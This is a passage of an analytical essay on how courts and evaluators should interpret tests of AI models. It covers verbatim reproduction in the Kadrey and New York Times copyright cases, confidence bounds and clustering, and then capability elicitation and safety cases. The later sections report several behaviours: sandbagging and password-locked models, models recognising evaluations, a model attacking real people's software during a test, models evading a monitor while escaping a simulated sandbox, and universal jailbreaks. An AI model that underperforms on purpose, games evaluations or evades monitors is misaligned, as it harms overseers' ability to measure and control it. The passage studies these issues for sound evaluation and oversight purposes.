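For most of the plaintiffs, the later measurements support the court's conclusion. Coverage of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4 per cent for every model tested. With 50-token prefixes, the models reproduced little of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* beyond its copyright notice. According to Cooper and colleagues, most of the plaintiffs' books followed that pattern. Counting near-copies might raise these figures, but if coverage of *Sandman Slim* rose in the same proportion as the Wikipedia result, it would still be below 1 per cent.

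The exception is *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the Coates essays used in the Phi 4 control. Coates was also a plaintiff, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of his book, although even 800-token prompts did not extract some long stretches. The statement that Llama will not produce more than 50 words looks wrong for this book and model if it refers to the total from all prompts. This still does not show that someone without the book could read it through Llama, because each prompt contained the text immediately before the passage. To show that, researchers would need to generate long sections from a short opening, as they did with Harry Potter.

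The measurements also weaken the court's explanation for the low output. Chhabria wrote that Meta's "mitigations", which included further training to stop Llama from repeating protected text, appeared to have succeeded. But Cooper and colleagues found little text from most of the plaintiffs' books even in models without chat training. If a model never memorized a book, its failure to print the book doesn't show whether the mitigations work. In describing the experts' tests, the court mentions no positive control, such as comparing how much of the Harry Potter novel Llama produced before and after the further training.

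None of this shows that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled wrongly on the evidence before it. The court wrote that its order affects only the thirteen authors, and it faulted them for failing to develop a better record. The case continues over other claims, and the court has set a deadline of 20 November 2026 for expert evidence on whether Meta also distributed pirated books while downloading them.

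The measurements refute broader claims that a reader might take from the ruling. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had testified that language models generally cannot reproduce a novel, a chapter or probably even a paragraph, except perhaps for a famous quotation that appears thousands of times in the training data. Meta told the court that "none of the original expression from any individual work remains in the model". Neither statement holds for Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter novel. If J.K. Rowling sued over that book, a court could not reasonably rely on the *Kadrey* finding to conclude that Llama cannot reproduce it.

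The same variation makes it harder for authors to sue as a group. Members of a class action need common facts and a common injury, but Cooper and colleagues found that memorization differed greatly between books, even between books by Coates. They conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization. To prove that a model contains a particular book, an author will usually need measurements of that book in that model.

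## What zero successes prove: samples and error rates

Experts can calculate the probability that an open-weight model such as Llama will produce a given passage. With a commercial chatbot, they usually have to count successes and failures instead, and often they find no successes. Simple arithmetic shows how much a result of zero proves. Both sides in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI have reported large counts of this kind, and how much those counts prove depends on what each side counted.

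### The rule of three

Suppose a model produces a certain output in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of success in another. A single run fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ at which $n$ straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound:

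$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. An expert with 10,000 failed prompts and no successes can therefore say that the success rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, or one in about 3,300, but not that it is zero.

The 95 per cent means that if she calculates bounds this way throughout her career, no more than about one in twenty will be too low. The chance that this particular model's true success rate is below the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what she had reason to believe before the test.

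To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a model's success rate is below 0.1 per cent, an expert needs about 3,000 runs without a success. For 99 per cent confidence she needs about 4,600, or about 6,600 in total if one run succeeds. If she restarts the count after a success and reports only the later runs without one, her stated confidence is too high.

A rate that looks negligible per run may not be negligible for a persistent user, who succeeds at least once in $k$ tries with probability

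$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model succeeds on 0.1 per cent of tries, a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Combined with the rule of three, this means that after $n$ failures, the test cannot rule out a chance as high as $1 - 0.05^{k/n}$ that a user with $k$ tries will succeed. If the user tries as often as the expert did, that chance is 95 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent, the expert needs about 58 failures for each attempt the user will make, or some 58,000 failures for a user who tries 1,000 times. The calculation covers only users who write the same kind of prompts as the expert.

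### Twenty-four conversations in 20 million

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. The federal court in Manhattan now handles that case together with suits by the Daily News newspapers, the publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment. The publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million works, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

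OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for these works and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The brief correctly gives the rate as 0.00012 per cent, or 1.2 per million. Another random sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different count, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

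OpenAI is therefore claiming that verbatim reproduction is rare, not that its models can't do it. At the same rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that over a billion people use its models each week. Both parties can truthfully describe the same result, one as a tiny percentage and the other as something that happens regularly.

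The brief adds that the publishers' own experts found "similarly minute" rates: 0.00011 per cent for The Times and the Daily News newspapers, 0.00002 for Ziff Davis, 0.000008 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002 for The Intercept. The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger collection than the 20 million conversations, because that rate would amount to only 0.4 of a conversation. The four rates also don't necessarily confirm one another. If each expert looked only for the client's own articles, the rates should be added together, which gives 0.00014 per cent, slightly more than OpenAI's own figure.

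OpenAI's rate also counts conversations that gave ChatGPT no occasion to reproduce a newspaper article, such as most requests for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned an article by these publishers, and all 24 reproductions came from those conversations, the rate among them would be 0.12 per cent, a thousand times the rate OpenAI reports. The one in 1,000 is only an illustration, but a court that knew the true figure could judge much better how often ChatGPT reproduces an article when someone asks about one.

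The longest verbatim passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. A test that required 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, would have counted only the 43-word passage. A search for verbatim text also misses close copies, so the count of 24 covers only verbatim reproduction.

### Zero in 68,000 outputs and zero in 710 articles

OpenAI's expert also ran two experiments on the models. In the larger one, he submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected works and found no reproduction in over 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, zero in 68,000 puts the rate per output below about 0.004 per cent, or one in 22,700. Zero in 710 puts the share of works that the model would reproduce below about 0.4 per cent, which could still be some 45,000 of 10.8 million works.

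Both calculations use the same experiment, but the bound of 0.004 per cent applies only to further outputs about those 710 works. To draw conclusions about the other 10.8 million, the expert has to treat each work as one trial, because outputs about the same work tend to succeed or fail together. Many of the prompts about an article may succeed if the model has memorized it, but none will if it has not, so the hundredth failure adds almost no evidence to the first ten. Statisticians call such groups of related trials clusters.

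Suppose the model reproduced 0.3 per cent of the works every time and never reproduced the rest. More than 32,000 works would be affected, and the average rate per output across all works would be nearly 70 times the bound of 0.004 per cent. A random sample of 710 works would still include none of the affected works about 12 per cent of the time. In that case the expert would record failures in all 68,000 attempts, and a million more prompts about the same 710 works would not reveal the mistake.

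Real cases fall between full independence and complete dependence. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each cluster and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If OpenAI's expert divided his outputs evenly, each work received about 96. With $\rho = 0.1$, a weak resemblance, the 68,000 outputs would be worth only about 6,500 independent ones, and the bound on the rate per output would rise to about 0.05 per cent. With $\rho = 1$ they would be worth 710. The same formula explains why an expert who runs one prompt 10,000 times with greedy decoding has carried out a single trial, since every run should return the same text.

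Even the figure of 45,000 is too favourable to OpenAI if some works come out only occasionally, because 96 outputs may not be enough to catch them. The possible number of affected works grows quickly as the rate for each work falls:

| How often the model reproduces an affected work | Chance that 96 outputs reveal it | Highest share of works consistent with the result | Number out of 10.8 million |
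|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 100% | 0.42% | 45,000 |
| One output in 100 | 62% | 0.68% | 73,000 |
| One output in 1,000 | 9% | 4.6% | 500,000 |

These are upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence, not estimates, and the true number may well be zero. The expert could have lowered them at no extra cost by testing more works with fewer prompts for each. If the expert had tested 6,800 works with ten outputs each and found no reproductions, the upper bound on the number of works that the model reproduces every time would have been about 4,800.

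OpenAI also objects to the figure of 10.8 million, saying the publishers' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of the works were used in training, PPC Land reports. If so, about 414 of the 710 would have been in the training data, and the bound would become 0.7 per cent of 6.3 million, which is still about 45,000 works.

### Results when experts tried to force the text out

In his other experiment, OpenAI's expert used what the brief calls "adversarial" prompting on 19 works, one from each of the publishers' outlets. After more than 9,400 prompts, or about 500 per work, ChatGPT had reproduced on average 2.3 per cent of the works' content, so this result is also above zero.

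An average over 19 works reveals little about the most exposed ones. It would be 2.3 per cent if the model had reproduced 2.3 per cent of every article, but also if it had reproduced 44 per cent of one and nothing of the other 18. The sample is also too small to find unusual cases. Even if the model reproduced none of the 19 articles in full, it could still reproduce almost 15 per cent of all articles in full. The expert drew the articles at random but took one per outlet, so the Times supplied only one of the 19, although it asserts 6,030,928 articles, more than half of the total. The average would have to give the Times's articles far more weight to describe the works in the case.

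Experts for The Times, the Daily News newspapers and Ziff Davis worked on a much larger scale. OpenAI says they used over 250 million prompts, non-public GPT models, and settings that the consumer version of ChatGPT does not offer. It says they obtained text from less than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each affected work.

Those percentages are small, but The Times alone has six million articles. If the share is just under 2.6 per cent, the experts extracted something from more than 150,000 works. Spread evenly over all the works of the three publisher groups, the 250 million prompts come to only 23 to 41 per work, fewer than OpenAI's expert used in either of his experiments.

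The publishers' result also shows the limits of the bound from the 710 works. A method that succeeds on 2.6 per cent of works should have succeeded on about 18 of the 710, and the chance that it would fail on all of them is less than one in 100 million. Luck therefore cannot explain why one side found nothing and the other found something in perhaps one work in 40. The experts must have differed in their prompts, their models or what they counted as a reproduction. A confidence bound covers only the uncertainty from trying a particular method a limited number of times, so even a much larger sample with no successes would not rule out a better method.

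OpenAI compares the 4.4 per cent with the 16 per cent of a book in the Google Books case. The comparison helps OpenAI's case for a typical article. But the average could be below 4.4 per cent even if a few thousand articles came out almost whole, and a court would need the full distribution to know whether any did.

### Three rates for three legal questions

The rate in ordinary use matters most for market harm, the fourth fair use factor. OpenAI relies on the appeals court's statement in Google Books that the copying must have "a meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the work. If verbatim passages appear in about one conversation in 830,000 and seldom exceed 40 words, they seem unlikely to replace a newspaper subscription. This is OpenAI's best evidence, and it fits Sag's view that courts should look at outputs under realistic conditions. It does not settle the publishers'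 separate complaints about close summaries and articles that ChatGPT retrieves from the web.

The same rate is nearly irrelevant to whether a particular output infringed copyright. A publisher that sues over a specific answer has to prove that the answer infringed, but doesn't have to show that such answers are common. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that a claim about a particular output would need its own infringement analysis.

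To decide whether the model itself contains a copy, a court needs the extraction rate under targeted effort. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt, the answer depends on how easily someone can extract the work. For any one article, the relevant number is how many prompts that article required, not the total of 250 million, which makes extraction sound difficult. Thirty prompts would be a modest effort. OpenAI's stronger point is about access, since the public cannot use a model that OpenAI has not released.

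The share of works affected determines how many claims could succeed. The publishers want damages for each article (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), so the difference between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent of 10.8 million works could decide the size of an award based on outputs. But the share is almost no help in judging whether a particular article was affected. In *Kadrey*, for example, Llama had memorized most of one plaintiff's book but had barely memorized the books of other plaintiffs in the same small group.

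If an expert report gives only one of these rates, the court may use it to answer all three questions. OpenAI's brief gives all three, but it cites the rates from ordinary conversations to answer the allegation that ChatGPT "extensively regurgitates" the publishers' works. That allegation could be about how often users receive the text or how many works the model can reproduce, and the chat logs can show only how often users receive it.

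### Which conversations could enter the sample

A confidence bound is also valid only if the expert sampled from the right population. Conversations outside the sampling frame, the list from which a sample is drawn, have no chance of selection. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. It also reports that the order to produce them did not affect business or education customers, or customers of the API (application programming interface), which companies use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The rate of 1.2 per million therefore describes consumer ChatGPT in those two years, not the API or later models.

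The sample of 20 million conversations was a compromise, because the publishers had asked for 120 million and OpenAI objected to the cost. OpenAI later proposed to search the logs itself for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing over all 20 million. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal and that Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The ruling has statistical value because the publishers' experts can't look for reproductions that OpenAI's search missed unless they also receive the conversations in which it found nothing.

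In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The Times sued, and kept deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it replaced over a million conversations chosen for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the replacements at 10 per cent of the sample. The two numbers add up to at least 1.73 million, or 8.7 per cent, so the 10 per cent figure is right only if the first group was well over a million.

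Replacing a tenth of a sample does little harm if the lost conversations resembled the others. For the true rate to be ten times OpenAI's figure, the two million missing conversations would have had to contain about 220 reproductions, about 90 times the rate in the rest. That seems unlikely if the loss was random, but users choose which conversations to delete, and someone who has just read a paywalled article through ChatGPT may be more likely to delete the evidence. The publishers also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. Confidence intervals don't account for this kind of selection bias. The 120 million conversations that the publishers first wanted would have narrowed the margin of error from about 40 per cent to about 16, but would have had the same bias if the same users had deleted the same conversations.

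Redactions could also distort the count. The publishers say OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "unusable". They say the cleaner version of January 2026 still hides names and web addresses. A search for a verbatim passage will fail if a redaction falls inside it. An expert could measure this error by inserting known article passages into some conversations, applying the same redactions and checking how many of those passages the search still finds.

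In its answer in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI called its conduct routine and said the publishers had mischaracterized events. On its website, the company presents its resistance to keeping deleted chats as a defence of its users' privacy.

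### The 88 million older conversations

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a second body of evidence, 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the regurgitation of protected books and news articles. The logs come from two collections, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had opposed producing the larger one. In passages that the publishers quote, it argued that these conversations came from "the same universe" as the 20 million, but also that they were not representative. Both can be true, since a collection drawn from the right population may still over-represent certain kinds of conversation.

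The available totals suggest that reproductions were rarer in logs from before the filter than in the sample, though one might expect the opposite. PPC Land reports that, in their opening reports, the experts alleged 68 regurgitations in 108 million conversations, the combined size of the two sets of logs. If the 24 from the sample are among the 68, the older logs supplied 44, or 0.5 per million, less than half the rate in the sample.

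That does not show the filter was unnecessary. According to the publishers, the sample includes conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages, but the older logs do not. Retrieval gives the system an article to copy even if the model never memorized it. The models and their users also changed over the period. To measure the filter's effect, an expert would compare similar conversations from just before and just after its introduction, or run the same prompts with the filter on and off.

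The ruling on the sanctions motion could determine whether a jury hears any of these calculations about ordinary use. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a court may presume that the missing data were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of their use. Otherwise, the court may go no further than necessary to cure the harm. The publishers also ask for sanctions under other rules that do not require that intent.

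OpenAI's own chronology of the case, whose latest entry is from 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in 20 million in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo reports that the summary judgment motions were still undecided on 2 November. PPC Land reports that, in their own motion, the publishers pressed their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, because they consider the issue premature against OpenAI until the court has ruled on sanctions.

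## Whether the testers tried hard enough

A test's results can depend on how hard the testers try. In the New York litigation, OpenAI's expert obtained no newspaper text in one experiment but obtained some in another that used adversarial prompts.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a capable, motivated user could draw out. Let $s_M(T, a, B)$ again be the probability that method $a$ succeeds at task $T$ at least once within budget $B$. The gap is then

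$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{user}}} s_M(T, a, B_{\text{user}}) \;-\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{test}}} s_M(T, a, B_{\text{test}}).$$

An expert can measure what testers got a model to do, but estimating what other people could get it to do requires a judgment about what they might try. Testers can also get more out of a model than users could. The publishers' experts in New York may have done so, because they used GPT models and settings that the public cannot access.

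### What changes the result

Prompts alone can make a large difference to a test's results. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract far more of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they used longer prompts.

More attempts also help, but how much computation an expert needs depends on her method. The same researchers' beam search measures the risk of near-copies with only a tiny fraction of the computation that random sampling needs.

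The testers' own time is also part of the budget. The AI Security Institute is a UK state research body that tests advanced models. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system it tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. A tester who stopped after an hour would have broken the older model and wrongly reported that the newer one was secure.

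The tools a model is given, such as software for running code, can affect the result even through details that look trivial. In an experiment described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the institute and its partners trained a model to do worse at hacking exercises when the description of its tools had the usual indentation of four spaces. Its success rate was at least 10 percentage points higher with two spaces. A tester who used only the standard layout would have underestimated the model without making any obvious mistake.

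Further training had the strongest effect in that experiment. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of models that the researchers had trained to underperform.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

Nobody can directly measure the elicitation gap for an ability that may not exist. But researchers can hide an ability that a model does have and check whether testers recover it. This provides a positive control for both the testers and their method.

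Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained a model to answer as well as it could when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

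Recovery was less reliable when the researchers had no good examples. When they trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, many of which were wrong, its performance often stayed far below its hidden level, however many answers they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers without showing the model any. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may fail to reveal abilities that exceed those of the people who supply the examples.

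Copyright experts who train a model on good examples of reproducing a novel have to show it the novel, and might then be teaching it the text they claim to find. They could train on some chapters and test on others. Training on unrelated tasks is safer but may reveal nothing. Both research teams found that such training did little to recover an ability when the examples came from tasks on which the model was not underperforming.

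Hofstätter and colleagues continued this line of work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), and the AI Security Institute then turned it into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had made any of the five. To mislead the blue team, the red team also gave some models odd behaviors, such as switching languages mid-calculation.

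In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could prompt the models, read their answers and inspect their internal activity, but not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and missed Cedar, which underperformed on most of the tests. The team said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It then caught Cedar but still classified only two of the five correctly.

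The blue team might have done better with more time. It never trained the other underperforming model on an example of the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the contest, the model regained its full performance. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing underperformance and detecting it. Training on one example always removed it, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made underperformance harder to detect.

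An expert who claims that a model cannot do something needs only the first of these. She does not have to explain why the model did badly, as long as she gave it a fair chance to do well. An opponent who accuses a developer of hiding an ability needs the second, and the contest gives reason for caution. One of the honest models was small, but the red team had padded it with layers that did nothing, so that it looked much larger. The blue team put the probability that it was underperforming at 95 per cent, although it was simply weak.

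If a court knows how often testers recover hidden abilities, it can judge how much their failure to find one means. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and $r$ the share of hidden abilities that the testers recover. If they never report an ability that does not exist, the probability that the model has it after they find nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}.$$

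Suppose $\pi$ is 50 per cent. If testers find nothing, it falls to 9 per cent when they can recover nine hidden abilities in ten, but only to 33 per cent when they can recover half. No recovery rate yet exists for general use. Taylor and colleagues decline to calculate one from ten models (five of them from a practice round) and a single blue team.

A planted ability, like a planted text, may be easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a hidden ability took two to four times as many examples in small models trained from the start to hide it as in models that learned to hide it later. Testers who recover planted abilities may therefore still miss natural ones, but missing a planted ability is a serious problem.

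### Models that underperform or recognise a test

Sandbagging can have several causes. A developer could train a model to fail an inspection, as Volkswagen built cars to hide their emissions. It could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by suppressing a dangerous skill it meant to remove. Or the model itself could underperform to avoid some consequence of doing well. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the AI Security Institute found that some models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

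A model that chooses when to underperform has to recognise when it is being tested, and recent models often do. In December 2026 the institute published results from its tests of unreleased models. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, states that in 96 per cent of runs a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

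The figure of 96 per cent matters most for alignment evaluations, which test what a model chooses to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no case of it. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary work. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. Students usually do their best in exams despite knowing they are being tested. Awareness alone therefore does not show that a capability score is too low, because the model would also need some tendency to fail on purpose.

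Believing it is being tested does not always make a model more cautious, either. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. An expert can therefore count a success as proof of ability even if the model believed nothing was real.

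A failure is harder to interpret, because researchers often do not know how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during the company's own behavioural tests, it found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that the company barely estimated how far or in which direction the behaviour changed. The objection seems fair. A developer that cites a model's failures as evidence could at least compare the model's scores on the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

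Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a useful check on whether it was trying. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, comes from this text. But the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. If a model's reasoning contains no plan to fail, that is now weaker evidence that the model tried.

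Refusals can hide ability more simply. In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs and succeeded unnoticed in 45 per cent of the rest. Counting refusals as failures would have lowered the success rate to 16 per cent. A user who found a way around the refusals might get a success rate closer to 45 per cent.

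### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes three kinds of argument that an AI developer can use. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it were able to cause the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not try.

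They suggest that a developer can support an inability argument by showing either that the model consistently fails relevant tests after serious elicitation or that it lacks an ability the harm would require. They expect the argument to work for today's models in their own field, the manipulation of a company's employees, but to fail as models improve.

Developers now make such claims in their risk reports, often with explicit hedges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report,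 and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in its argument but cannot discover that the tests missed something.

### How reviewers examined DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a more detailed inability argument in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

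- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a highly skilled human.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro failed tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are good.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers with experience in safety engineering and AI examined the case for about one day a week over three months. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. Two reviewers then each went through every step of one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. They recorded "defeaters", specific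 doubts that could undermine a step. The team also looked for ways the model could cause harm without the abilities the case assumed it would need, and built three counter-arguments. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural wish to confirm its own case.

The reviewers found that the headline claim was broader than the evidence. The claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text discussed only harm through scheming, and the abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable". The tests covered particular models in artificial tasks. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the relevant abilities on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in actual use. DeepMind had tested the model mostly on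 its own, without the memory, tools and other software that might surround it inside the company. The reviewers also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

The reviewers' challenge to the first part of the argument is more uneven. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code. These examples refute the broad headline claim, because a model with similar access could presumably make a similar mistake. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents that involved no stealth, and a saboteur would still have to get a harmful change past review. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

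The reviewers understood DeepMind to have chosen the broad wording deliberately. The company assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. It had listed several defeaters itself and still expected the case to hold in the near future, including for immediate successors within four months. It had published the tests so that others could examine them. DeepMind could add that the reviewers judged its paper as the basis for a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether the company had used it that way. A research paper can reasonably leave open some questions that must be settled before deployment. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

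### No search is exhaustive

A developer can reply to all such criticism that somebody can always imagine another prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks one. If a court or regulator demanded proof that no such prompt exists, every inability claim would fail, even a true claim about a tiny model that can barely complete a sentence. The reviewers' complaint that DeepMind offered no proof against sandbagging comes close to making this kind of impossible demand, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is not sandbagging.

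But some doubts are specific enough to check. For example, a critic might point out that the expert used 50-token prompts, when longer ones extracted far more of another novel from the same model. The expert could easily have tested longer prompts. The general objection that another prompt might work applies to every model, so it gives a court no reason to distrust a particular test. The reviewers' method aims to remove only *credible* doubts that could change the conclusion. A court could similarly set the general objection aside and expect an expert to answer the specific ones.

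The European Union's code of practice already points towards such a standard. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, explains that the code requires rigorous evaluations, elicitation methods that minimise sandbagging, and safety margins to allow for uncertainty. None of these requires an exhaustive search.

A standard of reasonable effort could start with the users the claim is about. If the claim concerns ordinary customers, a few days of varied prompting may be enough. If anyone can download the weights, the tests should include further training, because a determined user can do that too. The expert would state how much time, money and computation the testers spent, and show how the results changed as they spent more. If the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, the tests had not reached the model's limit.

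The standard could also require a blind trial, as a positive control, in which some copies of the model have been altered. The testers should report how many altered copies they missed and how many unaltered ones they wrongly suspected. They should also report refusals separately from failures.

The opposing side should be able to propose methods before the tests begin. An expert who declined to try an inexpensive method would have to explain why, and an opponent who proposed nothing would find it harder to complain later. This works only if the opponent knows enough about the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as a developer's employees, and that tests of the final version come too late to catch some problems. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become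 such an evaluator. Its proposal would be excessive for most lawsuits, but an expert who is allowed to send prompts only through a public website cannot say much about what the weights contain.

Finally, the expert's wording should reflect how hard the testers tried. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a quick test with 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR reported that its tasks could not establish a limit. METR also drew on other evidence, and concluded only that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" research and development for leading-edge projects lasting several weeks. An opponent can still dispute that conclusion, but unlike a bare "cannot", it specifies the work, the standard of success and the degree of confidence.

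## Refusal training and the removal of knowledge

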